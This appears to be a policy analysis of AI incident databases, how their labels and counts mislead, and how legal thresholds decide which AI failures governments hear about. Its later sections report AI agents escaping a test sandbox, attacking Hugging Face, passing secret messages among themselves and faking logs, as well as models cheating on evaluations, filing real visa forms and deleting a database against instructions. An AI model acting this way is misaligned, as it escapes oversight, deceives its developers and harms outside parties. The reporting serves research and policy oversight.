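Only the last stage depends on how a database defines an incident. The first five determine what reaches its editors or software, and losses compound across all six. Suppose AI has caused 1,000 cases of shocking chatbot behaviour and 1,000 cases of unfair credit scoring. If 90 per cent of the chatbot cases get through each stage, 531 become records. If 60 per cent of the credit cases do, only 47 become records. Chatbot failures would then appear about 11 times as common in the database, even with perfect categories and no labelling mistakes.

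The AIID relies on few people at the capture stage. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of its 5,866 submissions, and most of those who described their habits submitted articles they had happened to read. According to the database, the first large batch of records came from web searches, with a research assistant opening promising links from the first three pages of Google results. Two similar police cases have IDs only seven apart, although one is four years old, which suggests that someone may have gone looking for them. When a contributor takes an interest in a new subject, the resulting records can look like evidence of a new type of harm.

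AIM depends on news coverage rather than on individual contributors. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's data into 14 themes and rightly describes its findings as patterns in media coverage. A theme can decline because the harm has become rarer or because journalists no longer find it surprising.

Incidents that were never recorded need a different remedy from bad categories. An analyst who suspects a labelling problem can relabel the same records and see whether the ranking changes. In the invented example, relabelling the 578 surviving records would not recover the 953 missing credit cases. Finding those would take a survey of loan applicants or the bank's own data.

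## Do people and models agree on an incident's category?

Someone has to classify each incident recorded in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which lets outside groups apply their own categories. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* explains that reasonable people can have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. How often they do so matters for every count by category. If two labellers would disagree on a third of the cases, a gap of a few percentage points between two categories means very little.

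### One arrest under three schemes

In AIID incident 72, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The incident fits at least one category in each of the main schemes researchers have applied to the database.

| Scheme | What labellers record | AIID incidents covered | Incident 72 |
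|---|---|---|---|
| Harm taxonomy from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University | Whether harm is tangible (such as injury) or intangible (such as a violation of rights), and whether it has happened or may happen | Nearly 300 | Intangible harm that happened |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | What the system was for, how it worked and which technical faults caused the failure | 41 at first, at least 74 later | Translation; a neural network that learns from patterns of word use; skewed and limited training data |
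| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after release | 988 in the AIID, 1,600 in MIT's own tracker | AI; unintentional; after release |
| MIT domain taxonomy | One of seven risk domains, and a subdomain within it | As above | Several possible answers |

The GMF labels come from Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The other labels are based on an interpretation of each scheme's definitions.

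The domain taxonomy is the hardest to apply because it allows only one answer. The software made a mistake, which suggests "lack of capability or robustness". It also produced "false or misleading information", and it probably worked less well for speakers of some Arabic dialects, which suggests "unequal performance across groups". The police trusted a machine translation when someone's liberty was at stake, so "overreliance and unsafe use" fits too. Each of these four subdomains belongs to a different one of the seven domains, so counting only by domain would still require choosing one.

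### CSET's paired annotators

CSET has a strict definition of AI harm. Someone or something must have experienced a harm, or face one, and annotators must be able to link it directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Many incidents in the AI Incident Database don't meet this definition, so the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show two sets of counts.

| Sector | All incidents that CSET labelled | Incidents that meet CSET's definition |
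|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Education | 15 | 6 |

Applying the definition removes 60 per cent of the education cases but only an eighth of those in law enforcement. It also moves transport ahead of arts and entertainment. Which sector appears to have more AI harm therefore depends on whether a journalist copies the counts from before or after the definition is applied.

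Two annotators classified each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. This is about as careful as labelling gets in this field, and it should have produced good evidence of how often trained people disagree. But CSET doesn't seem to have published an agreement figure, and readers can't work one out from the final charts, which contain only the labels kept after review. The AI Incident Database hosts some annotators' separate labels, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so someone could probably calculate kappa (agreement corrected for chance) without labelling anything new.

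CSET annotated incidents from June 2022 to June 2024, then stopped without giving a reason in its notice. The cost of having two people read every incident may have been a reason. CSET may also never have meant to cover the whole database, since *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes the framework as an illustration of what annotators could do. That paper reports 214 incidents with CSET labels as of 2024, fewer than CSET's "nearly 300", possibly because some incidents had not completed review.

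### Causes that are "known" and causes that are "potential"

News reports seldom explain why an AI system failed, so annotators using GMF mark each label as "known" (nearly certain) or "potential" (probable). In Pittaras and McGregor's first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were potential. The incidents had an average of 3.8 technical failure causes each.

The ranking of causes can change if an analyst counts potential causes as well as known ones. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists distributional bias, a skew in the data that a system learned from, as a known cause of 39 incidents. That puts it fourth, behind generalisation failure (68), unsafe exposure or access (47) and lack of transparency (42). The page also lists it as a potential cause of 25 incidents. If no incident has both labels, the total is 64, and distributional bias moves up to second.

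Annotators also look at how others have labelled similar incidents. For the mistranslated greeting, they could consult the records of gender bias in Google Translate and of a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a news story, but if the first annotator wrongly blames limited training data, later annotators may copy the mistake. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that the label is right.

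### Measured agreement

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports agreement on AIID incidents, but for a narrower task than choosing a category. Raters decided whether incidents matched a question about injuries or damage involving autonomous vehicles, or one about chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm. For each incident, they answered yes, no or "indeterminate" to whether it involved the right subject (for example, an autonomous vehicle) and whether the harm in question had occurred. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, answered the same questions.

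| Average kappa | Vehicles: between humans | Vehicles: model and humans | Chatbots: between humans | Chatbots: model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Right harm | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Both (yes or no) | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In the last row, people agreed with the model more than they agreed with each other, but the model did worse than the humans in three of the four comparisons. The last row probably differs because of how the researchers combined the answers. An incident matched only if both answers were "yes", so "no" and "indeterminate" had the same effect. The model had instructions to prefer "indeterminate" when in doubt, and the combined score doesn't count it as a disagreement when one rater chose "indeterminate" and another chose "no".

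The samples were also tiny. Three people rated the vehicle incidents, which gives three pairs of humans and three pairs of a human with the model. Four people rated the chatbot incidents, which gives six human pairs and four human-model pairs. One person agreed perfectly with the model on the chatbot incidents, and no other pair came close. The researchers suspect label leakage, meaning that the rater may have seen the model's answers. Without that pair, the model's average agreement with humans on chatbot incidents falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, still above the average of 0.68 among humans. But one unusual rater can lower the agreement of several human pairs at once, so the remaining gap is weak evidence that the model is better.

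The researchers call the exercise a "sanity-check", which seems right, since they tested only one model, once. They also chose incidents from among the model's full matches, partial matches and non-matches. This gave the sample a different mix from the whole database, which affects kappa. The human figures may be more useful. Even with a precise question and a shared form, agreement between people was only 0.56 on whether an incident was a vehicle accident of the right kind.

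### How the MIT tracker labels every incident

People have annotated only a few hundred incidents, so anyone who wants categories for the whole database now depends on a model. Simon Mylius built the tool that became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which the company Arcola AI now runs. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool worked in April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first read the reports on an incident, summarised them, listed the harms and chose the MIT categories. In a second request, the model rated the severity of each harm from the list alone, because commentary in news reports had led it to misclassify some incidents. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision, so readers can see where it went wrong.

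Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points, on a scale of 0 to 10, for about 20 per cent of incidents. In June 2025 the scale changed to 1 to 5, and Mylius reclassified the whole dataset with a new version of the tool, according to *Incident Tracker* (2025). That kept the records consistent with each other but not with charts people had already saved, in which a "5" is the middle of the scale rather than "catastrophic".

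A year later, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) described a more formal test, a pilot study comparing eight language models with two expert reviewers who had read the reports independently. According to the tracker's website, the tool's agreement with the experts' consensus is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts" (MIT AI Risk Repository).

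This doesn't show that the model is as good as an expert. Suppose two experts each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases right and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68 per cent of cases, with both right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent. If the consensus they reach after discussion is always right, a model that agrees with it 68 per cent of the time is wrong in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for each expert. A fairer comparison would measure the model's agreement with each expert separately, or each expert's agreement with a consensus that other people had reached.

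### Why did the "high risk" share fall?

The tracker also estimates how the EU's AI Act would classify the system in each incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Risk Classification Overview* puts 3 per cent of incidents in the "unacceptable" class, which the Act prohibits, and 35 per cent in the "high risk" class, which it regulates. The tracker's current overview puts 5 per cent in the "unacceptable" class and 26 per cent in the "high risk" class. These differences alone don't show that fewer high-risk systems are failing or that more prohibited ones are in use.

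The older overview is undated, but it lists 426 incidents as 35 per cent of the total, which implies a dataset of about 1,200. The AIID had passed that number by October 2025. The tracker's home page, MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?*, gave a total of 1,498 in its June 2026 version and now gives 1,600, so the newer percentages probably date from the second half of 2026.

| | Older overview (probably autumn 2025) | Current overview (probably late 2026) |
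|---|---|---|
| Incidents | About 1,200 | About 1,600 |
| Unacceptable | 3%, or about 37 | 5%, or about 80 |
| High risk | 35%, or about 425 | 26%, or about 415 |

The tracker gained nearly 400 incidents, but the number classed as high risk could have risen by about two dozen at most, even allowing for rounding. Either almost none of the new incidents involved a high-risk system, or the tool moved some of the older incidents out of that class.

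Some of the fall in the percentage could be real. Around half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and many of these would face only the Act's lighter transparency duties. But that probably doesn't explain the whole drop, from 35 per cent among the old incidents to 6 per cent or less among the new ones, and a change of prompt or model seems likely to have contributed. Neither overview mentions such a change, so the two sets of percentages can't support any conclusion about a trend. Running both versions of the tool on the same 1,200 incidents would show how much of the drop came from the tool.

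### From ten kinds of harm to thirteen

Since June 2026 the tracker has also added to its list of harms. The original ten, based on CSET's taxonomy, cover areas such as physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage and privacy. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* now includes psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

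The new categories cover incidents that had no obvious place in the old list, such as a chatbot deepening a user's despair without leading to any injury. But they also overlap with the old ones. A fake sexual image of a child could already count as malicious content and a violation of rights, and could now also count as child abuse and psychological harm. The tracker's website warns that "counts overlap across categories" because an incident can cause several types of harm. Adding up the category counts would therefore show more harm after the change, even if the incidents were the same.

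The three added categories can also affect counts based on an incident's highest severity rating in any category, which the tracker lets users sort by. If the ten original ratings stay the same, three more can only raise the highest rating or leave it unchanged. For example, an incident rated "2" for financial loss would newly count as severe if it were rated "4" for psychological harm, one of the added categories.

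The lowest rating, "negligible", also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a count of every incident with a rating for environmental damage would include all 1,600.

### Who has to fix it?

Two incidents can cause the same harm but need different repairs. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) used AIID records to identify six ways AI leads to harm.

| Mechanism | Example |
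|---|---|
| Harm by design | An app that makes fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | Forum users imitate celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | A stolen-data case like EchoLeak, if a criminal had used the flaw |
| AI failure | Facebook's mistranslated greeting |
| Failure of human oversight | A driver stops paying attention while a driver-assistance system steers |
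| Integration harm | Starbucks's scheduling software gives staff unpredictable hours |

Harm labels are worst at describing cases like the Starbucks one. "Financial loss" is accurate, but it puts the workers' lost income in the same category as voice-cloning fraud. The scheduling software did what the company wanted, so better testing for errors wouldn't have helped the staff. In Chicago, gunshot detectors sent police to about 70 alerts a day, and officers took longer to reach people who had called for help. More accurate detectors might have reduced the delays, but so might a different rule about which calls come first.

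Hoffmann checked the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failures. Another 48 were either misuse or harm by design, but public reports didn't show whether someone had abused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. This matters because misuse calls for action by the developer of a general product, while harm by design calls for action against the maker of a harmful one. An incident could also have several mechanisms. The arrest over the Facebook post arguably has two, since the software failed and the police failed to check it.

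Hoffmann concludes that most incidents are unintentional. MIT's older overview, from about the same time and the same database, classes 51 per cent as intentional. Chance could explain part of the difference, because a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The rules also differ, since Hoffmann assumed that borderline cases between harm by design and integration harm were unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise.

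Comparisons are harder still because they depend on whose intention counts. In CSET's first scheme, which covered 100 early incidents, annotators judged intent from the viewpoint of the people responsible for the AI system and called only 4 incidents "deliberate or expected" (AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*). Those incidents came before the wave of deepfake scams, so a low figure is unsurprising. But a scam made with an ordinary voice generator is intentional for the fraudster and not for the company that runs the generator. A percentage of "intentional" incidents therefore means little unless the report states whose intention it counts.

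### The Agent Incident Registry

The same problem is more acute for incidents involving AI agents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 602 reports of agent-related events and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. They recorded separately who or what acted, how the event became public, which mechanisms were involved and whether anyone suffered harm. The registry lists EchoLeak as a demonstration and the Replit database deletion as realised harm.

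| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher or vendor disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realised harm appears in 184 records, or 38 per cent. That percentage depends almost entirely on the mix of sources. If security researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations next year, it would fall to 27 per cent, although agents would be no safer. Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted, removing the records from one independent research site would raise the share from 24 to 31 per cent.

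Kumar and colleagues classified mechanisms using OWASP's list for agentic applications and allowed several labels per record. The 451 records within the list's scope have 964 labels, and 350 of those records have more than one. Allowing only one label per record would have discarded more than half of the labels. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the totals to rank risks, partly because fixed rules assigned some of the labels.

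The registry can't be used to measure how well people agree on these mechanisms, because the second person who checked every record could see the first person's labels. That makes it easy to accept a plausible mistake, so Kumar and colleagues don't report a kappa. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which may have influenced which events they collected and how they labelled them.

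Keeping the fields separate does make some misleading patterns easier to spot. Among generative agents, 8 per cent of the records for simple assistants involve realised harm, compared with 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because most of the records for assistants are flaws that researchers disclosed before anyone was hurt, while those for autonomous systems include many more real attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of disclosures, demonstrations, attacks and accidents, the shares involving realised harm were 42 per cent for assistants and 45 per cent for fully autonomous systems.

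## How do legal thresholds decide which AI failures governments hear about?

Incident databases depend mostly on what companies, researchers and journalists make public. A reporting law can force a company to tell an authority about a failure nobody else has noticed, but only if the failure meets the law's threshold. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but California officials concluded that the breach fell below their state's threshold. Some attacks trigger several reporting duties and are counted in several authorities' totals.

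### Who has to report what

The OECD's definition of an AI incident is the broadest of the main ones. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses this definition in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and in a common reporting framework, which Sidhu and colleagues describe as a planned global benchmark. No one is required to report incidents under this definition, and binding laws use narrower terms.

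| Rules | Who reports | What qualifies | First deadline | What the public sees | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition and reporting framework | Nobody has to | Harm that has happened, with no minimum severity | None | Depends on who uses the framework | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 otherwise | No routine publication | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
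| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No routine publication | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident": three kinds of actual harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 | Yes, since January 2026 |
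| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | Annual reports from a state office | From January 2027 |

Article 73 has little effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for those. Under an amendment agreed in May 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 interprets "indirectly" broadly, so an AI system's misreading of a scan could be a serious incident if a doctor relied on it and harmed the patient.

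Near misses mostly fall outside these laws, except under the deception clause in California's definition, which applies before anyone is hurt if a model's behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators deliberately narrowed the bill so that some categories of incident count only if they result in harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York broadened its bill instead. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of RAISE tied incidents to a critical harm threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

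The laws also limit who has to report, whatever the harm. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, and RAISE works in a similar way. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a computing threshold can't account for AI agents, whose danger depends more on their autonomy, tools and where people use them. They point to a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models running on local computers powered a worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, it could do enormous damage without any frontier developer having anything to report. The developer of a freely downloadable model may also never learn what people do with it.

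### The breach of Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. To measure how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and got in using stolen credentials, among other methods.

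The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The table applies the definitions one clause at a time. New York's law would give the same results as California's.

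| Definition | Clause | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Injury or harm to health | None known |
| OECD | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| OECD | Violation of rights, including breaches of intellectual property law | Possibly, depending on what the agents copied |
| OECD | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Probably, because the agents compromised another company's servers |
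| EU | Death or serious harm to health | None known |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| EU | Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Possibly, if the agents took personal data |
| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable |
| California | Access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
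| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No |
| California | Loss of control causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| California | Deceptive techniques that subvert the developer's controls | Disputed |

The breach fairly clearly counts as an incident under the OECD definition. The definition includes harm from developing AI as well as from using it, so the breach counts even though the agents were still in a test. It also sets no minimum severity, so the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in is probably enough harm to qualify.

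The EU definition depends more on the word "serious". When KQED reported on the breach in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' or partners' data, so a company applying the definition then would have had to judge whether the breach was serious without knowing an important fact. One of the models was also unreleased, and it is debatable whether the AI Act covers a model before it reaches the EU market.

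GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that OpenAI did notify EU authorities. OpenAI most likely did so because it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Signatories therefore don't have to classify a hacking incident as "harm to property" to report it. OpenAI may also have reported as a precaution. Either way, the notification doesn't prove that the breach was legally a serious incident.

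### California's fourth clause

Three of California's four clauses require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The second also requires a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. So OpenAI had to report the breach only if it met all the conditions of the remaining clause, on deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and doubt that the breach met them all.

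The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence became stronger in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is hard to describe as merely using every available means to finish a task.

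The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED treats this as excluding safety tests like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking within a sandbox, and nothing suggests that it was meant to test whether agents would falsify logs or attack an outside company. Under KQED's reading, a developer would rarely have to report anything that went wrong in a test, even if the test had a different purpose.

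Finally, the deception must have demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries. One could argue that it was met, since California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents had just carried out a small one. But the break-in fell far short of causing $1 billion in damage, and the law doesn't specify how much the risk has to rise.

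The threshold for reporting is higher when an event must meet every condition than any single condition suggests. Suppose a company's lawyers think an event has a 60 per cent chance of meeting each of the three conditions, and that the chances are independent. The chance that it meets all three is about 22 per cent (0.6³), so the lawyers could reasonably advise that the company probably doesn't have to report the event, even though the event probably meets each condition on its own.

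At a hearing on 10 August, before the investigators published their findings about the logs, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". California still knew about the breach because both companies had announced it, and the state's attorney general has opened an investigation. The threshold affected what OpenAI had to tell the state and whether the state's totals will include the breach, so the EU may count it as a serious incident while California does not.

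### Is the threshold too high?

The usual argument for a narrow threshold is that an authority needs to notice the most serious failures among the reports it receives. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. The California Governor's Office presented the law as a way to protect the public while supporting innovation in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that it was meaningful and strong, but that his work wasn't finished.

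Arnold and Llerena reply that a law limited to mass harm mostly gives governments information they would get anyway, since a disaster that injured 50 people would be in the news. They also object that a company has to know whether its model was deceptive or had become more dangerous before it knows whether to report, although reports are supposed to help answer those questions. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so reporting more events would take fairly little work. They would keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

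This argument seems stronger than the defence of the current threshold, at least for escapes by frontier models. The breach involved a previously unknown software flaw, hundreds of cooperating agents and an uninvolved victim. A state that wants early warning of a catastrophe would presumably want a short report of such a breach. It could require one without also requiring reports of minor incidents, such as every laptop stolen from an AI company.

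Other incidents support the critics. After the breach, the public learned that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI's agents had earlier hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. GovAI notes that the public found out about recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, and doesn't list mandatory reports among the sources. If California's first annual summary contains no critical safety incidents, it will be a poor guide to how often models escaped in 2026.

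A low count could also reflect underreporting. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Companies decide first whether an event meets the threshold, so if they report nothing for a year, the state can't easily tell whether there were no reportable incidents or the companies interpreted the law in their own favour.

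Voluntary disclosure produced useful information about the breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. But OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research had access to records from only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. GovAI points out that notification doesn't guarantee an independent investigation in the EU either.

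GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would have covered the breach more clearly, but it would also matter more what counts as one incident. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted as a near miss, one evaluation with 1,200 agents could produce more reports than a year of real accidents, and the total would mainly reflect how much testing was done. Grouping related attempts from one test would make the total more useful.

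### A federal category for AI that exceeds its instructions

In October 2026, the US government began to build its own reporting process. Its "Super Intelligence Force", a task force set up after a run of incidents, warned developers that it would not tolerate delayed notification. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will design a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

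The next day, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The practices run from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting, and include notifying the government. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines two categories:

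- **SI control incident:** one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed. It counts whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.
- **SI control near miss:** an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An agent that escapes its sandbox and sends a message to the outside world has caused a control incident, even if the message is harmless. If operators find and close a gap in the sandbox before any agent can use it, that could be a near miss. Neither event would normally meet California's threshold.

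An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Prompt injection therefore doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. The agencies separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. The two categories can overlap, and the classifications below are an interpretation of the definitions.

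| Case | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal exploits a flaw like EchoLeak to steal a company's emails | No, because the criminal instructed the AI | Yes |
| Replit's coding assistant deletes a database after being told to change nothing | Probably | Arguable, because data was lost without an attacker |
| An Anthropic model submits real visa applications during a test | Probably | Probably not, because it used an ordinary public form |

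*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the last case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

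The agencies' definition allows one occurrence to include several actions, so the 20 applications needn't count as 20 incidents. They could count as one, because the same failure caused them all, or as two, because they happened in separate months. Conversely, the Hugging Face breach could count as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

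The word "significant" also leaves companies some discretion. For now, the agencies ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list common severity scores as future work. Two developers that follow the guidance could therefore report very different numbers of incidents from similar tests. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers a wider field than control incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. Michael's reporting system is also meant to include jailbreaks. The federal government has at least two scopes for AI incidents, and reports could fall simply because officials had moved from the broader scope to the narrower one.

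Another of Anthropic's disclosures concerns a model that sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. Under a rule like California's, which gives companies 15 days from discovery, that would probably have been on time if the event had been reportable at all. A company with weak monitoring can therefore comply while reporting months late, and its incidents may be counted in the wrong year. Automated monitoring doesn't entirely solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

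It is also unclear how firmly the federal government will insist on reports. In its October warning, the task force threatened unspecified consequences, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. In November, its officials urged agencies to go easier on companies over cybersecurity incidents for at least a year, because fear of punishment might discourage companies from sharing information. The source for this is an unnamed official quoted in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界. If the change works, reported incidents will rise because companies are less afraid to report them.

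In early December, six AI companies agreed to deadlines for hiring auditors, forming safety teams and setting internal standards. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments, all voluntary. None sets a deadline for reporting incidents.

### When one attack triggers several duties

The Hugging Face breach met few thresholds for mandatory reporting, but an attack on an ordinary European company can meet several, because the EU has separate laws for personal data, network security, finance and product security.

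In a hypothetical case, a bank in the EU installs an AI assistant from a software company and runs it on a cloud provider's servers. An attacker exploits a flaw in the assistant, steals customers' records and disrupts the cloud service. If the attack is serious enough to meet each law's threshold, the three companies have to report it under four laws.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers the duty | First deadline | Number of reports |
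|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Bank | A personal data breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | 1 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Bank | A major computer-related incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it | 3 |
| NIS2, the network-security directive | Cloud provider | A significant incident affecting its service | 24 hours | 3 |
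| Cyber Resilience Act | Software company | A flaw in its product that an attacker is exploiting | 24 hours | 3 |

The attack produces ten reports, because companies send an early notice, a fuller account and a final report under each of the last three laws. An analyst could count ten reports, four legal notifications or one attack. The laws also define their cases differently. The bank reports a data breach and a disruption to its operations, the cloud provider reports a disrupted service, and the software company reports a vulnerability.

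The Cyber Resilience Act imposes the newest of the four duties. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. They must send more detail within 72 hours of learning of it, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents that affect their products. The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

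This duty could apply to an AI failure that isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, because it depends on whether someone is exploiting a flaw, not on whether anyone has been injured. If another company had made the software with the flaw that let OpenAI's agents out of their sandbox, and the same attack happened now, that company might have to report it within a day. But the law that creates the duty defines exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and it isn't obvious that this includes an AI agent trying to cheat on a test. The manufacturer might therefore have to report the flaw when a criminal exploits it, but not when an AI agent exploits it in the same way.

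The AI Act could require more reports. The developer of the model inside the bank's assistant may have to notify the EU's AI Office if the attack counts as a serious incident involving its model. From December 2027, a credit-scoring system could also come under Article 73. To limit duplication, the Act requires companies with an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law to report under Article 73 only when the incident infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights. It applies a similar limit to medical devices.

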